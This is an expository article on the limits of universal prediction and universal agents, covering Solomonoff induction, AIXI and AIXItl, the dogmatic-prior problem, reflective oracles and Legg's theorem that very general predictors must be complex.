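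One remedy is to treat the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends. Sterkenburg objects that the set-up was supposed to be universal because bits can encode anything, which should include the end of the sequence. He lists several other attempts to interpret semi-measures, the latest by Wyeth and Hutter in *Value under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but still regards the missing probability as mainly a formal device for getting a universal member into the pool.

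Another remedy is to remove the leaks. Solomonoff normalised M by rescaling the probabilities of 0 and 1 at each step so that they add up to one, while keeping their ratio. The normalised version predicts at least as well as M. Discarding every program that writes only a finite string gives another version, which Leike and Hutter call the measure mixture. They worked out how computable each version is.

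| Version | Probability of a whole string | Prediction of the next symbols |
|---|---|---|
| M | Semi-computable, not computable | Limit-computable, not semi-computable |
| M, normalised | Limit-computable, not semi-computable | Limit-computable, not semi-computable |
| Measure mixture | Not limit-computable | Not limit-computable |
| Measure mixture, normalised | Not limit-computable | Not limit-computable |

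Leike and Hutter proved the negative results for the measure mixture only for certain universal machines, so the lower two rows may not hold for every universal machine.

The measure mixture is harder to compute because it depends on whether a program will keep writing forever. Solving the halting problem would tell us whether a program ever writes its next symbol, but we would have to check again after every symbol. In Leike and Hutter's proof, each number *n* has a program that writes *n* + 1 ones and a zero, then writes another symbol each time *n* passes a test in an endless series. The measure mixture gives extra probability to that opening string exactly when *n* passes every test. If a program's estimates settled on the mixture's values, we could use them to build a program that eventually settles on the right answer about whether any given *n* passes every test, but for some series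 of tests no such program exists.

### Acting before the estimate has settled

Leike and Hutter argue that theories of ideal learning are useless if an ordinary computer cannot approximate them, so they should be at least limit-computable. M's predictions meet this standard, since one can stop the approximation at any time and read off an answer.

Suppose a forecaster must announce tonight the probability of rain tomorrow. After an hour the program shows 0.9, but it might show 0.3 by midnight and return to 0.9 a year later. Running the program longer may make the estimate worse, which could not happen if the probability were semi-computable.

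Forecasters need a rule for when to stop approximating M. Sterkenburg points out that if a program can follow the rule, the approximation and the rule together are an ordinary computable predictor. For example, after seeing *t* symbols, we might run every program of up to *t* bits for 2ᵗ steps. This always produces a prediction, but Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence on which the predictions fail. If no program can follow the rule, the forecaster needs an uncomputable ability to use the predictor, and it is misleading to say that M is within reach.

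Widening the pool again, to all limit-computable predictors, does not help. Putnam's construction also works for machines that can consult the answers to the halting problem, so no limit-computable predictor is universal for that pool. According to Sterkenburg, the same arguments apply at every higher level of this hierarchy.

### The case for the predictor as an ideal

Solomonoff thought the predictor could be a "gold standard" for practical methods even though no one can compute it. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, whose textbook on Kolmogorov complexity is the standard one, write that his proposal "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction.

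Rathmanner and Hutter compare Solomonoff induction to perfect chess. A computer that searched every possible continuation to the end of the game would play perfectly, but the search is far too large for any computer. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching a small part of the possible continuations and estimating the rest. Similarly, quantum electrodynamics can in theory predict nearly all of chemistry, but the calculations are usually too hard, so chemists use approximations. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that in practice an uncomputable problem differs little from one that is merely infeasible. They concede that useful approximations may be more likely for infeasible problems, and that the existing approximations to Solomonoff induction are infeasible, crude or limited.

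Sunehag and Hutter defend Solomonoff induction differently, by deriving it from four demands on an agent's behaviour. The agent must make its predictions by choosing a program, and its preferences among bets must be consistent. Before it has seen any data, its choice between programs must depend only on their lengths and on the stakes. It must not change its choice when new data agree with the program it chose.

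The requirement on program length depends on how the programs are written, as Sunehag and Hutter show with an example. A closed box contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the code first separates fruit from vegetables and then apples from oranges, and each step is treated as an even choice, the carrot gets a probability of 1/2. If the code has one letter for each object, the carrot gets 1/3. Sunehag and Hutter therefore allow only universal codes, whose weights are never less than a fixed fraction of those from any other computable code, though that fraction can be very small.

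### Neth's dilemma

Neth presents the same problem with a string of ten 0s. On a natural universal machine, the program for endless 0s is shorter than the program for ten 0s followed by endless 1s, so the predictor expects another 0. On a less natural machine the second program is shorter, and the predictor built on it may expect a 1. Each machine gives its own version of M, and nothing in the theory says which to use. (A badly chosen machine does more damage to an agent that acts.)

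Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that, for any continuation of a short string, one can choose a machine that predicts it. They suggest putting existing knowledge, perhaps all of science, in front of the data so that the string is no longer short. As with Kolmogorov complexity, this helps only if one fixes the machine first.

The usual reply is that different versions converge. Any two versions dominate each other, so they assign probability zero to the same events. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 implies that, with probability one, two such predictors given the same data will converge on the probability of every event. Neth states this for the normalised versions. For any two versions, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, but both versions give these sequences a total probability of zero.

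The usual reply to M's uncomputability is to use a computable approximation. Neth argues that this reply is incompatible with the appeal to convergence. A usable approximation is a computable measure, and Putnam's construction shows that every computable measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then the convergence theorem no longer applies. In an extreme example, one predictor treats all data as fair coin tosses and another is certain of endless 0s. If the data are in fact endless 0s, the first predictor always gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2, while the second gives it a probability of 1.

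The disagreement can even grow. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one predictor considers possible something that another rules out, the first must give positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they see the same data.

Defenders of the theory must therefore either rely on approximations, whose predictions may depend forever on the choice of machine, or rely on convergence and defend a predictor that nobody can use. Requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences would restore convergence, but it means assuming in advance that some computable patterns will not occur, which is the kind of assumption the theory was supposed to avoid.

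Neth considers the objection that an agent could hold M itself as its beliefs and use approximations only to calculate them. He accepts that this would solve the problem if it were possible, but he finds it plausible that a physical agent can have only computable beliefs. That claim is the least secure step in the argument, because it depends on what it takes for an agent to have a particular belief, a question he leaves open. The argument also shows only that agreement is not guaranteed, so two sensible approximations might still agree on all the data anyone ever encounters.

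### Sterkenburg's verdict

Sterkenburg reached a more negative conclusion in 2026, that there is no universal prediction method and that M is not much use as an ideal either. He rejects the defence that M is the best available compromise between Putnam's two conditions because it is nearly computable and learns every computable pattern. He argues that M could equally be said to fail both conditions, since it is not computable and its pool includes semi-measures that are not usable predictors. If we drop the demand for computability altogether, a mixture of the computable measures is simpler and leaks no probability.

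He also questions what it means to approximate M. Given any computable method, one can design a universal machine on which a time-limited version of M is exactly that method. Every learning algorithm is therefore an approximation to some version of M, so we learn nothing about how good one is by calling it an approximation. Chess is different because its rules determine perfect play, and we can compare a program's moves with perfect play in positions simple enough to solve.

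The advice to get closer to M is similarly weak. It gives no way to tell which version to aim for, or which of two approximations will do better on the data we are likely to have. M's advantage over ordinary predictors is that it can learn every computable pattern, and every computable approximation loses that advantage. A computable mixture still keeps the loss bound against the predictors it includes, which is a good reason to include many. But Sterkenburg doubts that anyone needs Solomonoff's theory to reach that conclusion.

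Many people also value the theory as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Rathmanner and Hutter see a justification in M favouring short programs even though it starts from unbiased coin tosses. Sterkenburg rejected this in his doctoral thesis, *Universal prediction* (2018). M learns every computable pattern because it dominates every computable measure, and the proof works for any positive weights, including weights that favour some complex programs over simpler ones. The unbiased tosses are not essential either, since feeding U biased tosses would give exactly the same class of predictors over all suitable universal machines.

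This dispute affects how people interpret current machine learning. In *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues studied the functions computed by neural networks with random parameters. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, with probabilities that roughly halved for each extra bit of complexity, as measured by a common compression algorithm. They noted a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction and suggested exploring the link to its optimality. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be significant, but he thinks the comparison adds little, because the network has one particular bias, matching one compression method, and researchers still have to find out which kinds of data that bias suits.

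## AIXI: the same limits for an agent that acts

Hutter's 2000 technical report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, described AIXI, which extends Solomonoff's predictor to an agent that acts. Like the predictor, AIXI is uncomputable. It also has a new problem, because an agent never sees what would have happened if it had acted differently.

### The agent and its formula

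At each step *t*, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1, which together make up the percept eₜ. A *policy* is a rule that maps the whole history so far to the next action. An *environment* assigns probabilities to the percepts, given the actions, and no percept may depend on later actions.

AIXI considers every semi-computable environment ν₁, ν₂, …, including leaky ones, and averages them:

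ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = w(1) ν₁(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) + w(2) ν₂(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) + …

The weight of an environment is 2 to the power minus its Kolmogorov complexity, so this is the Solomonoff mixture with actions as an extra input. If the agent has a lifetime of *m* steps, AIXI's action at step *t* is

argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

Here max(aₘ) means the largest value over all choices of aₘ, and Σ(eₘ) means the sum over all possible eₘ. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ξ gives the probability of a complete history, and the bracket before it contains the total reward still to come in that history. The last sum averages over the final percept, the last max picks the best final action, and so on back to the present, where argmax gives the best action itself. Actions and percepts before step *t* are the ones that occurred, so past data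 affect the choice through ξ. For an endless lifetime, we multiply later rewards by ever smaller discount factors to keep the total finite.

For example, suppose an agent has two buttons and two steps left. The first button always gives a reward of 0.5. The second always gives 1 in environment A, which has weight 0.4, and 0 in environment B, which has weight 0.6. If the agent presses the first button twice, it gets 1 in total. If it starts with the second button, it gets 2 in A by pressing it again. In B it gets nothing on the first step, switches to the first button, and gets 0.5. The weighted average is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, so the agent starts with the second button. With only one step left, it would choose the first, because 0.5 is more than the second button's average of 0.4.

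With *m* steps left, the second button is worth trying only if the weight of A exceeds 1/(m + 1). An agent that has 100 steps left and gives A a weight of 0.001 never presses the second button, and so never finds out which environment it is in.

### The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

In 2007 Legg and Hutter turned Legg's definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a number. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write the score of a policy π as

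Υ(π) = w(1) V(π, ν₁) + w(2) V(π, ν₂) + …

where V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of π in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An environment of complexity 10 counts 1,024 times as much as one of complexity 20. Legg and Hutter's original sum covered only computable environments without leaks and had no explicit discounting.

No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because one environment in the sum always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, whatever the agent does. AIXI has the highest possible score because it is defined to maximise this sum.

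For any margin, however small, some program scores within that margin of AIXI. Because of discounting, rewards after some step *k* hardly matter, so the program only needs a finite lookup table of AIXI's actions for every history up to that step. This argument proves that the table exists but gives no method for filling it in.

### Why no program is AIXI

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is not computable on any universal machine. The proof is a version of Putnam's construction that uses rewards instead of symbols.

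Suppose some program computes AIXI's actions. We can then write an environment that runs this program alongside the agent. The reward is 0 as long as the agent's actions match the program's, and 1 at every step from the first deviation onwards. This environment is computable, so AIXI assigns it some positive weight, say 2⁻⁵⁰⁰.

In this environment AIXI always earns 0. It learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so its expected future reward approaches 0 and eventually falls below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. But the environment assigned probability 1 to everything that happened, so its weight after the data is still at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. Deviating would earn the full reward there, so the expected reward of deviating is at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. That is more than AIXI expects from the action it chose as best, which is a contradiction.

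### Ties and nearly optimal actions

AIXI might still have been limit-computable, as M's predictions are. One obstacle is that AIXI has to choose the best action even when two actions have equal or almost equal values.

The difficulty arises even for an agent that knows its environment. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1/2, and the reward for action β depends on a program *p*. If *p* stops after *n* steps and prints 1, the reward for β is 1/2 + 2⁻ⁿ. If it stops after *n* steps and prints 0, the reward is 1/2 − 2⁻ⁿ. If it never stops, the reward is 1/2.

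A program can easily find an action whose reward is within 0.001 of the best. It runs *p* for ten steps, and if *p* has not stopped by then, either action is close enough. But no program can find an exactly best action for every *p*. Such a chooser would have to pick β whenever *p* prints 1 and α whenever *p* prints 0. We could then write a new program that runs the chooser on the new program's own text and prints 0 if the choice is β and 1 if it is α, which makes the choice wrong. Either action is best in a tie, but the chooser cannot distinguish a tie from a very small difference.

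The best action in this example is still limit-computable, because we can start with α and switch to β if *p* ever stops and prints 1. A nearly best action is therefore one level easier to compute than the best one, and Leike and Hutter prove upper bounds with the same pattern at every level.

AIXI's values depend on ξ's predictions, which are only limit-computable, so the same limits apply one level up. Suppose a program's estimates of the values of actions α and β both approach 0.7. If the higher estimate keeps alternating between them, a program that always picks the action with the higher estimate never settles. It does settle if it switches only when the other action's estimate is higher by more than 0.01, because it never switches again once both estimates stay within 0.005 of 0.7. The agent's permitted loss can even shrink towards zero over time, at any computable rate.

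*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) states that an algorithm could produce a series of outputs that eventually converges to AIXI's exact action. For a finite lifetime, the estimated values of the actions do converge, but the choice based on them may not converge when actions tie.

The other obstacle is leaky environments, which can end. For an endless lifetime, Hutter's original definition of value counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. Leike and Hutter give the example of an environment in which action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action β gives a tiny reward and the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent that follows the original definition chooses β. To calculate such values, a program would have to determine which histories continue forever, the same problem that made the measure mixture so hard to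 compute. Leike and Hutter therefore revised the definition to count every reward the agent receives.

The table gives their results for an endless lifetime.

| Definition of value | Exactly best actions | Nearly best actions |
|---|---|---|
| Original: only histories that never end | Not limit-computable on some universal machines | Not limit-computable on some universal machines |
| Revised: every reward received | Not computable, at most one level above limit-computable | Limit-computable on every universal machine |

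Leike and Hutter summarise the first row as showing that AIXI is not limit-computable. Their bounds leave open whether choosing exactly the best actions under the revised definition is limit-computable. They wanted a limit-computable agent as an ideal, and the nearly optimal agent in the second row is the one that meets this requirement.

### AIXItl and the cost of trying every program

A limit-computable agent cannot be relied on to meet a deadline, so Hutter also designed a computable one. AIXItl considers only programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most time *t* to choose each action. At every step it runs all of these programs and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest predicted reward. Since there are about 2ˡ such programs, each step takes time of order t × 2ˡ.

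For *l* = 100, this means about 1.27 × 10³⁰ programs. If each takes a microsecond and they run one after another, a single action takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ years, roughly three million times the age of the universe. A computer that ran 10¹⁸ of the programs every second would need about 40,000 years per action. A hundred bits is only about twelve characters of text, and each additional bit doubles the time.

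To compare programs, AIXItl also requires each one to give an estimate of its own future reward along with its action. A program could be chosen just because its estimate was inflated, so AIXItl accepts only programs that it has proved never overestimate. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* describes how AIXItl searches for these proofs before it starts to act, by checking whether each string of a chosen length *L* is a valid proof. The search takes on the order of L² × 2ᴸ steps, or about 10³⁴ for 100-bit proofs.

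AIXItl is guaranteed to do at least as well, by this standard, as every program within the limits that has a short enough proof. The guarantee does not cover programs that lack such a proof, however well they act.

Hutter considered a simpler design that would average over all environments within similar limits and then search every possible future. He rejected it because its guarantee was too weak. In chess, it would be guaranteed only to match players that spend time *t* on exhaustive search, and such players are very poor.

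AIXItl takes much longer than *t* to act, so it is not one of the agents it is compared with. Hutter notes that there may be no agent limited to time *t* that is at least as good as every other agent with the same limit. Monte Carlo approximations of AIXI avoid the huge search by sampling some possible futures.

### A prior that stops exploration

The choice of universal machine changes a Solomonoff predictor's total loss by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. Their main example is the *dogmatic prior*, a set of starting weights that can make AIXI follow any computable policy, however poor, as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small chosen threshold.

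Let π be a computable policy, such as always doing nothing. We can define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, and pays 0 forever after the first deviation. Now consider the mixture

ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

for a small number ε. It still gives positive weight to every environment that ξ includes, so it is also a universal mixture.

With ε = 0.01, ν has 100 times the weight of ξ. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes, so its observations never change this ratio. Deviating would bring no reward in ν, and ξ has less than 1 per cent of the combined weight, so the expected reward from deviating is always less than 0.01. If the agent expects more than 0.01 from π, it follows π and never tests whether the punishment is real.

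Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. With this prior, AIXI earns an average of 1/3 per bit, less than the 1/2 it would earn by tossing a coin. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem, because once it has learned that π's next guess will be wrong, it loses nothing by deviating from π.

The same change of mixture would hardly affect a predictor. ξ′ includes ξ with weight 0.005, so its total loss exceeds that of ξ by fewer than 8 bits on any data. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, but AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. It learns to predict those results correctly but can remain wrong forever about what other actions would lead to.

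For an agent with a fixed lifetime of *m* steps, Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior*, which makes all actions equally good. With two possible actions, each program for the universal machine that defines this prior begins with *m* extra bits, and a 1 in position *k* swaps the meaning of the two actions at step *k*. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so every action has the same expected reward. The machine is very unnatural, since it has no program of *m* bits or fewer.

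Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the dogmatic prior problem to pools that do not contain their own mixture, by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes deviations from π. The exception is a class of environments in which the agent can always get back to any situation. Its performance there approaches the best possible if it also plans further and further ahead.

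### What happens to the claims of optimality

In 2003 Hutter wrote that there were strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Leike and Hutter examined the formal versions of this claim and concluded that every known optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or dependent on the choice of universal Turing machine.

AIXI's maximal Legg–Hutter score depends on using the same universal machine for the agent and the measure. For any version of AIXI, we can define an environment that gives reward 0 forever after AIXI's first action and reward 1 forever after any other first action. If a new measure gives this environment a weight of 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. If we instead keep the measure fixed and change AIXI's machine, a suitable dogmatic prior can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily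 close to the minimum. For some machines, a policy of always doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy π, if another policy acts differently after some history, there is an environment that produces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever for doing what π does and 0 forever for anything else. The other policy does worse than π in that environment, so it cannot be at least as good everywhere.

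Under a different standard, an agent's performance must eventually approach the best possible in every environment. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no agent can meet the strong form of this standard. The weaker form requires this only of the agent's average performance over time. Laurent Orseau had shown that AIXI fails this too, but Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which has an extra exploration component, meets it. Leike and Hutter doubt that it is a good standard, because BayesExp has to try actions that it expects will lose it a great deal of reward. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, because even the best possible performance there is poor and easy to match.

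The bad priors may come from contrived machines, and AIXI may behave well on a natural one, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010 by looking at how easily universal machines simulate each other, but the distribution he sought does not exist. Another proposal is to accept only machines that can simulate a reference machine, and be simulated by it, with short programs, but someone would still have to choose the reference machine. The test may also be too weak, because Leike and Hutter's bounds suggest that both programs can be quite short for a dogmatic prior built on a simple policy.

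### Why AIXI is missing from its own environments

The mixture ξ is one of the environments that AIXI averages, because of the same leaks that let M belong to its own pool. But the pool contains only semi-computable environments, and an environment that contains another AIXI generally isn't semi-computable. AIXI's learning guarantees assume that the true environment is in the pool, so when two AIXIs interact, neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

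Game theorists call this the *grain of truth* problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game and update their beliefs about each other's strategies. If each player gives positive probability to what the others actually do, the players learn to predict each other and approach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing strategy alone. The difficulty is finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

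The class of all computable strategies fails because it leaves out the strategy of a player who learns to beat every opponent in it. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player whose beliefs cover every computable opponent eventually learns to beat any opponent that follows a fixed program. If a program could compute this player's moves, an opponent could run that program and always choose the winning reply. That opponent would also be following a fixed program, yet the player would never learn to beat it. The player's strategy is therefore not computable, and two such players would each have ruled out the other's strategy in advance.

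In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced a way round this, the *reflective oracle*. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions for a program. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program *p* print 1 with probability greater than *q*?", where *p* may itself consult the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above *q* and no if it is below *q*, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly *q*.

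The oracle's random answers block the diagonal argument. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and both answers are allowed. Players in the equilibrium of matching pennies likewise show heads and tails with equal probability.

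In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to build a class of strategies with a grain of truth, and showed that some of these oracles are limit-computable. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues extend the construction in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They point out that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem. Their class contains all computable strategies and the best responses to every reasonable set of beliefs about the class. If players with such beliefs know the game they are repeating, their play eventually comes within any chosen margin of a Nash equilibrium.

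If the players don't know the game, they also have to explore. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. These agents also approach an equilibrium, and they are limit-computable.

The class cannot include all limit-computable strategies, because it contains a limit-computable mixture that dominates all its members, and Putnam's construction rules out such a mixture for all limit-computable strategies. The oracle keeps the class closed by preventing programs from reliably doing the opposite of its predictions. No one can run these agents exactly, since the oracle is only limit-computable.

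The same method helps an agent that predicts its own behaviour. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which learns a distribution over the policies it might be following instead of planning every future action. They proved that it approaches AIXI's performance if its own policy belongs to the class of policies it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows how to meet this condition with reflective oracles or a variant called a reflective universal inductor. Wyeth and colleagues independently reached a similar result with reflective oracles.

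### Is AGI defined only relative to a set of tasks?

The Legg–Hutter measure weights environments by simplicity so that nobody has to choose which tasks matter, but the choice of universal machine affects how much weight each environment gets. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues more broadly that an agent can count as an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of time, memory and other resources. Without these, Majumdar holds, claims that a system is an AGI and predictions of when AGI will arrive are undefined.

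The basic argument is correct. If an agent does well on one task and badly on another, it passes under a distribution that always selects the first and fails under one that always selects the second. This is a good reason to ask what tasks someone has in mind. But Majumdar also claims several stronger results that the proofs don't support.

Majumdar's theorem covers only changes in the distribution larger than the failure rate that the definition of AGI allows, so it does not show that an arbitrarily small change can make an AGI fail. Suppose an agent may fail on 5 per cent of tasks and actually fails on 1 per cent. If the new distribution changes the probability of every set of tasks by at most 4 percentage points, the agent still passes. Only an agent already at the limit is vulnerable to arbitrarily small changes. According to a related theorem, no agent is robust if some permitted change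 to the tasks lowers its performance by more than the agreed margin. The theorem is supposed to cover any allowed failure rate below one, but the proof works only if that rate is zero.

Another theorem, titled "No Distribution-Independent AGI", considers a finite list of tasks and proves that an agent's lowest average score over all distributions equals its score on its worst task. For example, an agent that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three tasks averages at least 0.7 under every distribution. This is evidence against the title, since an agent that passes every task passes under every distribution. Majumdar objects that adding one adversarial task would ruin a worst-case standard. That is true for some families of tasks. If the family includes predicting every computable sequence, then for any computable agent, Putnam's construction gives a task it fails. But that limit comes from the choice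 of family, and a list of tasks that people actually perform doesn't have to include one like this.

Majumdar also claims to rule out unlimited transfer from familiar tasks to new ones. The theorem bounds the gap between an agent's average score on the tasks it practised and its average score on new tasks from the same distribution. It therefore limits how misleading the practice scores can be, but gives little information about how much practice helps.

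The paper's most ambitious claim is that no program can certify whether an agent is an AGI, so an AI system cannot verify its own generality while improving itself. Majumdar relies on Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. However, the theorem applies to all programs, including those that run forever, whereas Majumdar's definition admits only agents that stay within a fixed budget. An agent that must finish within a fixed number of steps can read only a limited amount of input, so a program could in principle run it on every input it has time to read. If that program can also calculate the distribution and the scores, it can work out the agent's results to any accuracy, and only exact borderline cases remain in doubt.

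Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a checker that is right about every program. The halting problem is also undecidable, yet we can prove that many particular programs halt. Similarly, a system might be able to verify itself or a particular successor without a test that works for all agents.

Majumdar is right that "human-level" is imprecise, because people differ and are good at different things, but the term can still have clear cases. If a machine did at least as well as skilled people on every task in a long and varied list, with comparable resources, it would at least match them overall, however those tasks were weighted.

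## Legg's first theorem: a very general predictor must be complex

Putnam proved that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence, but a computable predictor might still learn all the fairly simple ones. In 2006 Legg asked whether such a predictor could itself be simple. If a program of a few hundred bits could learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits, it would be an elegant theory of prediction that someone could run, and few people would need the sequences it couldn't learn. Existing methods fell well short of this. Predictors based on data compressors such as Lempel-Ziv, for example, learn some complex patterns but not others.

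### The question in exact terms

A predictor here is a program that takes any finite string of bits, always finishes, and outputs 0 or 1 as its guess for the next bit. Its complexity K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses, so unnecessary code in a predictor doesn't raise its complexity.

Legg writes Cₙ for the set of sequences with complexity at most *n*, meaning those that some program of *n* bits or fewer generates, and Pₙ for the set of predictors that learn to predict every sequence in Cₙ. The question is whether any predictor in Pₙ has complexity much less than *n*.

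As before, the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data. Legg considers only predictors that give a definite guess, because Putnam's construction also works against random guesses.

### Why a short general predictor looked possible

A single computable sequence is easy to predict. If a program *q* generates it, a predictor can count the symbols so far, run *q* until it has written one more, and guess that symbol. This predictor is only slightly longer than *q*.

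A predictor can also learn sequences far more complex than itself. One that always guesses 0 will learn a million coin tosses followed by endless 0s, a sequence with a complexity of about a million bits. Legg gives a less trivial example in his thesis, a predictor that tries pairs of numbers (*a*, *b*) in a fixed order and checks whether the data consist of *a* symbols followed by a repeating block of *b* symbols. For 1101010, the pair (1, 2) fits because the string is a 1 followed by 10, 10, 10. The next guess is therefore 1. This short program learns every sequence that eventually repeats, including one that repeats the same million coin tosses forever.

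A short predictor can learn some enormously complex sequences, but a predictor that can learn all sequences up to some high level of complexity must itself be complex.

### The lower bound

Legg uses Putnam's construction, in which a program writes the opposite of each guess by a predictor *p*, and adds a bound on the program's length. The program consists of the shortest version of *p* and a fixed wrapper of *c* bits, so the sequence it generates has complexity at most K(p) + c. The predictor *p* is wrong about every symbol in this sequence.

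Now suppose that *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It does not learn the sequence that the wrapper generates, so the complexity of that sequence must be more than *n*. But its complexity is at most K(p) + c, and therefore

K(p) > n − c.

If the wrapper takes 200 bits, for example, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 must be longer than 9,800 bits. For *n* below 200, the bound is negative, so every predictor satisfies it. The constant *c* depends on the universal machine but not on *n*.

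Dawid had already remarked that a forecasting system for a family of probability distributions must be more complex than one for any single member. Legg points out that Dawid did not use an exact measure of complexity or consider the complexity of the sequences themselves.

The theorem also applies to the predictor for repeating sequences, which learns some extremely complex sequences but fails on a sequence about as simple as itself.

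### A predictor that almost reaches the bound

Legg also shows that a predictor of slightly more than *n* bits is enough. The predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits and copies one whose output matches the data. Some of these programs will never write another symbol, and the predictor cannot compute which ones, so it has no way to determine how long to wait. Legg solves this by building in the number *h* of programs of up to *n* bits that write endless sequences.

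Suppose there are only four programs.

| Program | Output | Writes forever? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 000000… | Yes |
| B | 010101…, very slowly | Yes |
| C | 0110, then nothing more | No |
| D | Nothing | No |

Here *h* is 2. Suppose the data come from B and the predictor has received 0101. It runs all four programs in parallel until two of them have written five symbols. C never writes a fifth symbol and D never writes any, so the two that finish must be A and B, however slow B is. Of these, only B's output matches the data, so the predictor gives B's fifth symbol, 0, which is correct.

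The predictor can guess wrong earlier. After seeing 01, it waits for two programs to write three symbols, and A and C may do so before B. In that case it wrongly guesses 1, because C's output begins 011. But C cannot cause errors after its fourth symbol, and in general every program that stops writing eventually has no effect on the guesses. There are finitely many programs that never stop, so after enough symbols, the only ones that still match the data are those that generate the right sequence.

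The number must be exactly right. If the predictor had 3 built in instead of 2, it would wait forever after the fourth symbol. If it had 1, it would stop as soon as A had written enough symbols and might never look at B's output.

There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of up to *n* bits, so *h* takes at most *n* + 1 bits, plus about 2 log₂(n + 1) bits to mark where it ends. For *n* = 1,000, the predictor therefore needs about 1,021 bits plus a fixed amount of code. The length of the shortest predictor in Pₙ is between *n* minus a constant and *n* + O(log *n*) bits, where O(log *n*) means at most a fixed multiple of log *n*.

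This proves that the predictor exists but does not show how to build it, because no program can compute *h* for every *n*. If one could, the predictor could run that program instead of storing *h*. It would then need only some fixed code and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, so for large *n* it would be much shorter than the lower bound allows. For the same reason, *h* has no description much shorter than *n* bits, so its digits have almost no pattern and can't be replaced with a few general principles.

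### Sequences that only long predictors can learn

Legg restates these results using a new measure, the predictor-based complexity of a sequence, which is the length of the shortest predictor that learns the sequence. Predictor-based complexity is never more than a constant above ordinary Kolmogorov complexity and can be far below it. A million coin tosses repeated forever have a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, but their predictor-based complexity is only the length of a short program that detects repeating blocks.

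The measure does more than ignore a complicated beginning. Ignoring the beginning would explain why coin tosses followed by endless 0s have a low value, but not why the repeating block does. Wherever we cut that sequence, the remainder still contains the whole block, so its Kolmogorov complexity stays high. Legg writes in his thesis that he was surprised nobody seemed to have studied such a natural measure before.

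A general predictor might have to be long only because it has to cover many different sequences, each of them easy to learn separately. Legg proves that this is not the whole explanation. For every *n* there is a single sequence that no predictor shorter than *n* bits can learn, although a program of *n* + O(log *n*) bits generates it. That program repeats three steps:

1. Collect all the predictors shorter than *n* bits.
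2. Find the one that has made the fewest errors so far, taking the earliest in a fixed order if there is a tie.
3. Write the opposite of that predictor's next guess.

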